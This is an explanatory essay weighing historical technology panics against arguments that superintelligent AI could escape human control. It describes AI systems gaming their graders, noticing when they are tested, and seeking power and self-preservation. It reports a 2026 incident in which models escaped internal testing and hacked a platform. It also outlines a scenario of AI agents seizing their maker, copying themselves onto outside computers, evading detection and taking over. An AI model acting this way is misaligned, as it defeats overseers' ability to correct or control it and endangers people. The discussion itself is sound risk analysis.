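# Past fears about new machines and the case for concern about superintelligent AI

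## Fears of machines taking over, from 1863 to 2026

For more than 160 years, some writers and scientists have warned that machines could displace humans as the dominant power on Earth. Today the warnings are about superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, though leading AI companies are trying. Doubters respond that people raised the alarm over many earlier technologies and the predicted disasters did not come. Those who worry reply that a machine able to outthink its makers is fundamentally different from a loom or a bicycle. A third group expects AI to change society greatly but gradually.

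Marie Boran (2026) lists past panics in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, a September 2026 column for the Irish site TechCentral.ie. They include the first electronic computers, which newspapers called monsters; "grey goo", the idea that self-copying nanomachines might consume the living world; "Frankenfood", a nickname for genetically modified food; and "bicycle face", a condition Victorians thought women would get from cycling. She predicts that a columnist three decades from now will look back on today's fear of AI as one more panic.

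Ten days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, had argued the opposite. In a post that Axios quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Coxon was not replying to Boran, but that sentence gives the natural reply to her list, which is that this case is different.

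### Three kinds of fear

Boran's list combines three kinds of fear that have little in common. The first is that a new device will corrupt habits, health or morals. Examples include bicycle face and present worries that chatbots weaken people's skills or friendships. The second is that people will lose their jobs, which Boran thinks is partly justified. She cites a survey in which 71% of Irish respondents worried about their jobs, and she accepts that automation eliminates jobs. The third, which this section covers, is that a technology will kill people on a vast scale or escape human control and take over.

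Morris (2026) divides it further into existential and catastrophic risks in *VET*, a scheme for sorting public talk about AI. Existential risks would end the human race, for instance through a superintelligent system at odds with human values. Catastrophic risks would harm many people, often because someone used a powerful AI system to design weapons or commit serious cybercrime. Of Boran's examples, only grey goo and the 1940s computers are plainly fears of catastrophe, and only the computers involve machines more intelligent than people.

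### The first statements of the takeover fear

People told stories about artificial servants turning on their makers before computers existed. The historian Stephen Mihm, writing in the Sun Journal, traces these stories through the golem of Jewish legend, a clay creature brought to life by incantations, and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). According to Mihm, Charles Darwin's theory of evolution shifted the fear from monsters to machines, because if humans had evolved, something superior might replace them, and machines were already stronger.

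Samuel Butler, a young Englishman in New Zealand, obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived, according to the book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. On June 13, 1863, the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which applied Darwin's theory to machines, under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler argued that machines had advanced quickly, from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, while animals and plants had barely changed. He suggested that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped living things. People also kept adding to the machines' "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to become for them what intellect had been for humans. He predicted that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

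Butler expected machines to keep people alive and treat them about as kindly as people treat livestock, because machines would need people to feed, mend and above all build them. He saw that this need would protect people only until machines could reproduce without help, and he noted that machinery already helped to make machinery. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and said that if anyone called this impossible, it only proved that people's servitude to machines had already begun.

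Butler may not have meant all of this. He returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), reads the novel's call to halt mechanical progress as ridicule of those who opposed machines. Critch and Russell (2023) make the same argument seriously in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale harms from AI. In their story, automated companies take over production through a series of profitable steps, until people rely on them too heavily to shut them down.

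Karel Čapek imagined machines revolting rather than people becoming dependent on them. In his play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a firm manufactures humanlike workers and makes them ever more lifelike. The robots realize that they are superior to their makers and decide to kill them off. Mihm reports that Čapek called them golems "made with factory mass production". The factory was the new element, and it spreads the danger beyond the people near a single golem, because a popular product is everywhere by the time its owners learn that it is dangerous.

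Electronic computers arrived in the 1940s, and press coverage mixed admiration with dread. Proudfoot quotes newspapers warning that "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Neither she nor Boran, who uses the same quotations, names the newspapers, so they are poor evidence of how common the fear was. They do show that some journalists expected room-sized calculating machines to take over, although those machines had no ability to do so.

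Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, understood what those machines could do better than the journalists did, and he still took the long-run prospect seriously. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* relates that in 1949, after the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued against the idea of machine intelligence in a lecture, Turing replied in The Times of London that machines might eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms in any field. In talks he gave in 1951, Turing said that speakers usually comforted their audience by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, but that he could offer no such comfort. A machine that could think might therefore think better than people do. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and then "we should have to expect the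 machines to take control". He thought that if this happened at all, it would almost certainly happen within a thousand years.

Boran thinks Turing laughed off the danger, because Turing compared it to that of being overtaken by the pig or the rat. Turing also joked that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Proudfoot also finds gentle mockery in Turing's words, but with "a serious edge", and her reading fits the rest of what he said better.

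In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), shifted the worry from the machine's power to its instructions. Critch and Russell summarize his concern as the difficulty of ensuring that "the purpose put into the machine" would match what people actually prefer. On this account, a machine that never rebels can still do great harm if it does exactly what its makers specified and they specified the wrong thing. AI researchers now use the word misalignment for a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want.

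In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good added the fear of runaway improvement. A machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, with people falling further behind each time. Critch and Russell describe Good's worry as rapid, recursive self-improvement that leads to a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This would make Wiener's problem much worse, since nobody may have time to notice a badly chosen purpose and change it.

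People had speculated about ever-accelerating progress before Good, and one early forecast proved wrong. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams started in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended it to technology in general and later to thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that superintelligent machines would bring such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build them first.

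Butler and Turing set no such deadline. Butler wrote of "the course of ages" and Turing of a millennium, and both were describing machines that nobody had built. No takeover has happened in the decades since, which is strong evidence against the view that one was close, including when journalists held it in the 1940s. It does not test the claim that machines cleverer than people, if built, would be hard to control.

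### What a frontier model is

That claim is now closer to being tested because the machines have changed. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it.

To build such a model, engineers set up a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, feed it an enormous amount of text, and have it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next predictions a little better. Engineers therefore don't write the model's behavior line by line, as they would write a payroll program. They call this stage pretraining, and Coxon worked on it at Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). In later stages, the company has the model attempt tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the numbers again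 to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

Nobody chose those numbers one by one or can tell just by reading them what the model will do in a new situation, so its developers find out largely by testing it. Wiener's "purpose put into the machine" therefore enters indirectly. Developers reward behavior that looks right to them and hope that the model has learned the aim behind it. One weakness of testing is that models now notice when someone is testing them, according to Coxon, who called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

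Superintelligence is a higher standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Morris defines as AI that can match or surpass human performance on nearly all tasks. Current models are very uneven by either standard. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), calls them superhuman at pursuing goals in mathematics and software engineering but severely limited in intuition and creativity.

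### Why the argument revived in autumn 2026

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned on September 8, 2026. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he told TIME that he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control, not because of any single breakthrough. His post accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", which combines Good's idea of machines that improve themselves with Vinge's idea that competition drives people to build them. He left before his Anthropic shares vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as a sales pitch for the company's technology.

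Staff who stayed at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Attention surged further when the chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on these risks. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. President Trump resisted a slowdown and lashed out at Anthropic, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts*.

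Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar earlier warnings since 2023, several from more senior people. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

Lichtenberg's explanation is mostly about the audience. By September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos survey had found that 64% of respondents opposed building data centers rapidly, so a public already hostile to the industry was receptive to dire warnings about it. Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which dried out during 2026 through events such as the July incident in which OpenAI models escaped internal testing and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He also suspects that Coxon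 told AI safety advocacy groups of his plan beforehand and asked them to amplify the post. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread true or false warnings, so 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon is right.

Who gives the warning may matter more. Boran concedes that the loudest warnings now come from AI's own creators and calls this "a genuinely new development". It is less new than she suggests, because Turing gave a similar warning, but there are far more such people today, and they work on systems that exist. Lambert grants that many of them forecast AI's abilities better than he did. He also thinks that life inside the labs, with its "religious energy", distorts their judgment, and that nobody has proved that self-improving AI would bring the dangers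 they predict. He considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure seriously.

The quarrel continued in November. The day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety publicized a statement, now signed by more than 1,000 people, on the risks the company was taking, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

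### Where the sides part

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over AI's future are fundamentally disagreements about how technology changes history, and that technical expertise alone cannot settle them. Most of the disagreement is over three questions.

Boran sees past alarms as a series of errors that should make people trust the next warning less. A researcher who worries about AI doubts that fears of bicycles and tomatoes belong in the same category as fears of a machine that can plan.

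Turing had to reason about machines that did not exist, whereas researchers can now measure what frontier models do well, where they fail and how they misbehave. It is debatable how much they can infer from this about far more capable successors.

If AI's abilities grow steadily, people can see a danger coming and respond to it. But if Good was right about self-improvement, the time between the first clear sign of danger and a loss of control could be very short.

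## The view that fear of AI repeats a familiar mistake

Ten days after Coxon resigned, the political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, described fear of AI as the latest in a long series of similar fears. After the First World War, prominent people in Britain predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization. After the Second, H. G. Wells announced that the end of life was close and inescapable. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was heading for a nuclear war and that he believed nothing could prevent it. The Cold War then ended with almost no fighting. According to Mueller, the alarmists turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and "were left with AI" when those threats faded.

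Mueller's earliest example is weaker than he suggests. He presents the British prediction as a fear of chemical weapons, which the armies of the Second World War hardly used. But the prediction comes from a 1932 speech about aircraft by Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, which Ben Landau-Taylor quotes at greater length in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. Bombers later devastated parts of London, Dresden and Tokyo, so Baldwin was right about the danger from aircraft, though wrong about its scale.

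In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis is blunter than Mueller and calls the idea that AI threatens human existence "nonsense with no basis in fact". He lists past predictions of catastrophes that never occurred. The New Republic declared an age of famine in 1964, but an age of obesity followed. Writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. Lewis also includes a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. That is an odd example, since by his own figure Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years.

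These writers disagree about whether the fear of nuclear war, the most important case on their lists, was a mistake. Mueller counts it among the failed alarms. Lewis thinks nuclear war was the one technological danger that really threatened human existence, and that films such as *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove* made it the template for imaginary ones. Landau-Taylor thinks a nuclear war could kill a hundred million people without ending civilization. The number of past fears classed as mistakes therefore depends heavily on which sceptic is classifying them.

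Landau-Taylor's own thesis is that "demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". He dates the demand to 1918. Victorian intellectuals had worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public barely noticed. The idea that technology would destroy civilization found a mass audience only after industrial warfare had shocked people, and that audience has since moved from bombs to overpopulation, pollution, global warming and AI.

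### Novels, jazz, cinema and the Walkman

Sceptics also cite smaller, funnier cases. The website Pessimists Archive collects old newspaper alarms about new technology. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) compiles a similar set for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation.

The Saint Paul Globe reported that an 11-year-old was sent to an asylum after repeating lines from a cheap novel. When records spread jazz in the 1920s, headlines blamed the music for murder, suicide and bodily ailments, and a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. In 1916 Britain's home secretary, Herbert Samuel, attributed much of a rise in juvenile crime to films. In 1932, as home secretary again, he told Parliament that there would probably be more crime without the cinema. Castro and McLaughlin (2019), in *Ten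 Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recount that in 1982 a New Jersey town banned people from wearing a Sony Walkman while crossing the street.

Some of this evidence should be read with care. Grady and Castro cite an 1878 New York Times piece that recommended a "hemp rope" for Thomas Edison, inventor of the phonograph, but the piece reads much more like a joke than a sign of panic. They also grant that the composer John Philip Sousa, who thought recordings would ruin singing, had a fair complaint about companies copying composers' work. American musicians' alarm was exaggerated, but it led them to stop recording in 1942, and they won royalties in return for ending the ban.

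When the US government blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, compared the move to banning the printing press to keep people stupid, according to Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*. That comparison was about access to AI rather than extinction. He has "zero concerns" about extinction, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In Seoul in October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean site iNews24.

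### How a panic is supposed to work

A list of failures shows that alarms have been wrong but not why. Sceptics therefore add an explanation, which begins with individual psychology.

Michael Shermer (2026), in *AI Apocalypse Redux*, asks readers to imagine Lucy, a small prehuman primate who hears a rustle in the grass. If she assumes it is a predator and it is only the wind, she has made a false positive error and lost a little time. If she assumes it is the wind and it is a predator, she has made a false negative error and may die. Because the second error is far worse, evolution favored animals that treated most rustles as predators. Humans inherited this habit, which Shermer calls patternicity, along with a tendency to see hidden agents behind the patterns. When Microsoft, several banks and US air traffic control had outages in November 2026, people linked them and suspected that terrorists,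 a hostile state or rogue AI was responsible. Shermer found separate, ordinary causes, including a software bug and a network overloaded during router upgrades.

The example also supports caution. Lucy is usually wrong about the rustle, but she is still right to move because the rare predator would kill her. But her policy makes sense only because moving away takes little effort, and false alarms about technology can do serious harm. Castro and McLaughlin cite research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of lives in African countries that delayed approving them.

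The next part of the explanation is social. Grady and Castro describe a "tech panic cycle" with four stages:

1. **Trusting beginnings.** Few people outside the field know the technology. Fear is low, but critics begin to describe harms that it might cause.
2. **Rising panic.** Threatened industries join the critics, journalists compete for the most dramatic story, and politicians repeat the fears in hearings and draft laws.
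3. **Deflating fears.** Ordinary people use the technology, find it useful and see that many of the predicted harms have not arrived.
4. **Moving on.** The old fears look ridiculous, and the critics turn to the next invention.

Some independent evidence supports the role of familiarity in the third stage. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young.

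As a general account of technology, though, the cycle has a serious gap, because it doesn't account for fears that turn out to be justified. Grady and Castro advised governments in 2023 to hold off on new laws aimed at generative AI until the final stage. That advice does no harm if the technology is safe, but a dangerous technology never reaches the final stage, so a government following the advice would have no point at which to act. Grady and Castro do acknowledge that some past fears were legitimate and that society often adapted to reduce the risks.

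Sceptics often borrow a second model from the psychologist Amy Orben, who studies how digital technology affects young people. She had found that its effect on their well-being was tiny, about as large as that of eating potatoes, according to the magazine Future, and wondered why so many people believed otherwise. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, named after the Greek king who had to roll the same boulder uphill forever, describes a cycle that begins when a new technology spreads and worries the public. Politicians want to calm people, so they give psychologists money and encouragement to study it. Because psychologists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, they cannot build on earlier research into radio or television and must start again. By the time they have useful answers, the public is worrying about a newer technology.

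Orben's complaint differs from Grady and Castro's. She argues that the cycle wastes research effort and delays policies that would make technologies benefit society. That would be a problem whether or not the fears were justified, and a worse one if they were. Her model explains why worries keep returning, but it isn't a reason to ignore them.

### The argument in steps

These pieces fit together into one argument:

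1. For at least a century, people have repeatedly warned that a new technology was about to do enormous harm.
2. Nearly all of those warnings proved false or badly exaggerated.
3. Known causes, including a bias toward seeing threats and the rewards for spreading them, produce such warnings whether or not the danger is real.
4. The warning about superintelligent AI is of the same type and has the same causes.
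5. Therefore it is probably false or badly exaggerated too.

The economist Jeffrey Miron presents this view as probable rather than certain. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, he allows that this time could be different, "but we would bet against it".

People often use a much weaker version of the argument, which infers from one failed alarm that fear of AI is also mistaken. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and worries about AI himself, came across a thread arguing that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and coffee proved safe. He compares this to arguing that because someone was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish, AI must also be a fish. One failed alarm shows only that alarms can fail, which people already knew. The coffee example is also poor, because kings feared that coffeehouses would foster revolution, and Alexander notes that organizing in coffeehouses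 did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

The strong version, with all five steps, is a respectable argument. If alarms of this type nearly always fail, we have reason to start out doubtful about the next one, just as an investor should doubt a scheme that promises to double money in a month.

Step 3 supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, however. If people would be equally likely to sound the alarm whether or not AI was dangerous, then the alarm isn't evidence either way. A listener should disregard it and judge the technology on the other evidence, but shouldn't conclude that the technology is safe. Landau-Taylor accepts this and says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He objects that people who predict doom tend to jump from "this could happen in principle" to "this will happen soon", leaving out the difficult steps in between.

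### Alexander's objection

Alexander mainly disputes step 2. He agrees that there are many false alarms, or warnings about things that turned out not to be seriously harmful. But there are also many missed harms, which people ignored or dismissed until the damage was done. His examples include tobacco, lead in gasoline, the painkiller OxyContin and the growing tension in Europe before 1914. Anyone who wants to correct for a human bias toward panic must first show that false alarms are more common than missed harms. Otherwise, an opponent can point to the opposite bias, a tendency to ignore danger. Alexander rates the chance of anyone showing this as "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'".

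He also explains why another amusing example of a failed alarm should change few minds. If someone looks for evidence that Russia will win a war and reports that it has good tanks, listeners learn very little, since any large army is good at something. Someone who looks for failed alarms will likewise find some. An archive of pessimists who were wrong leaves out those who were right, such as the doctors who warned about cigarettes.

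Sceptics can reasonably reply that only predictions of the end of civilization should count, since those are Mueller's subject. This excludes tobacco, which killed enormous numbers of people but which nobody expected to end civilization. Every prediction in this narrower category has failed. But people would see that record however large the danger had been, because if one of the predictions had come true in full, nobody would be left to compile the list. The broader category, which includes tobacco, has an informative record, but a mixed one.

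Alexander admits that his own side uses the weak form of argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this story a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible, but he then realized it has the same structure as the coffee argument: experts were once wrong to call something impossible, so they may be wrong again. Many experts have also been right to call things impossible, as with perpetual motion machines.

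### Whether a 10 percent forecast can be wrong

Morgenthau said nothing could stop a nuclear war, and he lost credibility as the years passed without one. Mueller finds today's forecasters "more cagey" because they give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, so they can say they were "90 percent right" if humanity is still here in ten years.

He is correct that a single decade would settle little. Suppose someone starts out evenly split between two views, that the risk over the decade is 10 percent and that it is zero. After ten uneventful years, that person should still give the 10 percent view about a 47 percent chance of being right.

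Forecasters usually make many forecasts, though, and these can be judged together. If a forecaster is accurate, about one in ten of the events they gave a 10 percent chance should happen. If none of 30 unrelated events of this kind happened, that would be evidence that the forecasts were too high, because accurate forecasts would produce this result only about 4 percent of the time (0.9 to the 30th power).

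The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy. For each forecast, it squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster's score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. A 10 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* recalls that in 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds of the human race surviving the threat of nuclear war to 2000 at "about three to one against survival". That is a 75 percent chance of extinction, which scores 0.56 because the extinction did not happen.

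This method answers Mueller only in part. It requires forecasts of separate events, but a thousand researchers who each give AI a 10 percent chance of killing everyone have all forecast the same event. If that forecast came true, nobody would be left to record it. People can check how the same forecasters did on nearer questions, such as when AI would master a given task. A good record on those questions is a reason to listen to a forecaster, but it cannot confirm the 10 percent estimate. Landau-Taylor goes further and cites the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock for the view that predictions of something like the arrival of superintelligence are not informative.

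A forecast can't be checked this way unless it has a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, once predicted superhuman machine intelligence by 2021, according to Grady and Castro. He now declines to give dates. Landau-Taylor is also suspicious of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario. *AI 2027* later stressed that 2027 was only its single most likely year for human-level AI and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Giving dates looks like the better practice, because people can check them.

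### Who gains from the alarm

Many sceptics add that the AI industry profits from fear of AI. The columnist George Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, writes that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry says that it will kill everyone. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls this "doom trolling". On this view, warnings that AI could end the world attract investors because they imply that the technology is powerful.

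LeCun suspects a different motive. He argues, in a list that Muffett reproduces in *It's nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*, that if the public believes AI could kill everyone, governments will leave it to a few tightly regulated companies and ban open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, so successfully that the companies now seem to believe it themselves.

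One reply is that companies don't usually sell things by frightening customers. A reader of Newport's blog pointed out that the fossil fuel industry hid the harm its products did. Another reply is that people have given up jobs over the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger, and Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested.

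In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, the machine learning pioneer said that young people who resign know they will attract attention, get to feel virtuous, and claim to be giving up money when they already have their stock options. That may be true of some, but it does not fit what Coxon gave up at Anthropic. Gary Marcus's assessment in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) is more useful, because he considers extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy and still defends Coxon against attacks on his character. Marcus thinks Coxon was well placed to report what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but that some of his claims about what AI will do were speculation outside his expertise.

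Resignations are good evidence that people are sincere, though sincere people are often mistaken. The order of events is stronger evidence against the claim that the industry invented the fear. Turing and Wiener gave their warnings decades before an AI industry existed to profit from them. Landau-Taylor, who has no sympathy for the alarm, reports that Yudkowsky's predictions of imminent superintelligence helped inspire Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to found their AI companies.

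## The view that superintelligence is unlike earlier machines

People who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic seldom defend the old panics. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the California group that Yudkowsky founded. When Canadian members of parliament asked him about earlier scares, he agreed that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong about the effects, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He added that some were right, and gave nuclear weapons as his example. A loom automates one task, but his main point was that a general AI system could "automate the process of automation", which he called "different in kind".

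Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the best-known case for this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, it runs:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them, so they do not know in detail why a system behaves as it does.
2. Training may therefore give a system aims that nobody chose.
3. A system far more able than people could pursue those aims against their wishes and win.
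4. If the first such system has the wrong aims, people will not get a second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They do not say when. Kelsey Piper, who reviewed their book for the magazine The Argument, accepts that building one would be catastrophic, but in 2025 she thought superintelligence was probably a long way off.

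### Machines that nobody designed

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies unfavorably with NASA. In 1967 a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. The engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and traced the probable cause to a silver-plated copper wire near a leaking coolant line, where a door had worn away the insulation. NASA later sent seven crews to land on the Moon, and six succeeded.

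When an AI system misbehaves, the company can't trace the problem to a faulty part. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it instead retrains the system until the bad behavior is rare. Their example is sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Companies had not eliminated it by August 2025, months after well-known cases that Yudkowsky and Soares link to psychosis and suicide.

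One of Piper's readers answered that people have been building software they cannot fully reason about for over 30 years, and that "the less fancy word for misalignment is software bug". This is partly fair, since nobody understands the whole of a large operating system. But an engineer can fix an ordinary bug by finding and changing the faulty lines of code, and a trained network has no such lines. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, says researchers only have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

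This is the least disputed of the four steps, but it proves little by itself. Doctors recommended aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. Not knowing how something works is much more dangerous if it can act on its own.

### Aims that nobody chose

"Being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things," Hinton said in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a report for Forbes Australia, describes his lecture and that of Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Both pointed out that the method rewards a high score whether or not the system wants to help. A system that tries to help and one that tries to please the grader may score equally well during training, so the training cannot favor one over the other. The two would act differently later, when pleasing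 the grader and helping require different actions.

The unwanted aim need not be hostile. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an old blog post by Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, who thought it more likely that a superintelligence "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing another goal. He noted that most goals could make use of resources that people now use. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton says AI systems will also tend to seek power and preserve themselves, because both help with almost any other goal.

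Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic are more hopeful. Nolan reports that they say more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, although the lapses can do more harm. But a system with bad aims would also behave better in tests if it were clever enough to know what its graders wanted, so the trend is weak evidence about whether the companies are building systems with good aims.

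The second step is also only that training *may* produce the wrong aims, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in their book's title that everyone dies. That conclusion requires nearly all the aims that training could produce to be fatal. Altman's remark about resources is a reason to think they would be if a system's goals are like a random draw from all possible goals. But the draw is not random, because developers train these systems on human writing and human approval. How much that helps is one of the main disagreements between the two sides.

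### Whether intelligence brings power

Many critics accept that AI systems pick up unwanted aims but deny that intelligence would enable a system to defeat humanity. One of Piper's readers pointed out that people are nowhere near eradicating *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria, even though they are far more intelligent than it and would benefit from its extinction. Readers also noted that many academics are much smarter than the politicians who govern them but gain almost nothing from it. One doubted that a million Einsteins in a data center would have more control over the world than the Trump administration.

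Other readers replied that people differ little in intelligence, so other things often decide who wins, but a machine might be far outside the human range. It could think much faster than a brain, and anyone with enough hardware could make millions of copies of it.

The survival of mosquitoes is a better argument against human extinction than against loss of control, because mosquitoes have no control over which marshes people drain. They survive because they breed quickly and need nothing from power stations or factories. People do need power stations and factories, and computers help to run them.

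The Einstein example is harder to answer. Power over people comes from money, office and loyalty, and intelligence is only one way of getting them. Piper replies that a superintelligence would not have to seize power if people handed it over. She thinks it is hardly an extraordinary claim that giving control of the economy to "something you don't understand which doesn't like you" is a bad idea. A superintelligence also would not need robots at first, since it could pay or persuade people to do physical work.

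*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes a faster scenario from Christiano, in which a group of AI agents gains control of the company that made them and copies itself onto outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. To succeed, the agents would have to beat human defenders at several quite different tasks, including breaking into computers, avoiding detection and keeping what they had taken.

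Piper disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much hardware a superhuman system would need. She thinks he expects intelligence to come to need very little computing power, and she doubts that even 1,000 advanced chips will be enough for such a system any time soon. The disagreement matters because people would know where to find an enormous data center and could cut its power, while a system that needed only a few racks of chips could be almost anywhere.

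### A first failure with no second attempt

Airplanes became safe partly because investigators study every crash. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this work with keeping fatal accidents in the United States below one per 20 million flight hours. They think people could not learn from a rogue superintelligence in the same way, because by the time one exists, "humanity has essentially already lost".

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2019 that AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and that people would learn from the smaller failures. He thought there was a 90 percent chance that things would go well by default. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects his view and other sceptical arguments, along with replies to them.

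Yudkowsky and Soares reply that danger does not rise in proportion to ability. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon. Shah was right that small failures would come first. Nobody knows whether the lessons from those failures will still apply to a system that can see through the safeguards built on them.

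The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing specific safeguards for such a distant technology to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He meant that early safety research is futile. But if he is right, the first chance to test safeguards properly will come when a superintelligent system is already running, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

AI companies hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. Christiano says this too, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence.

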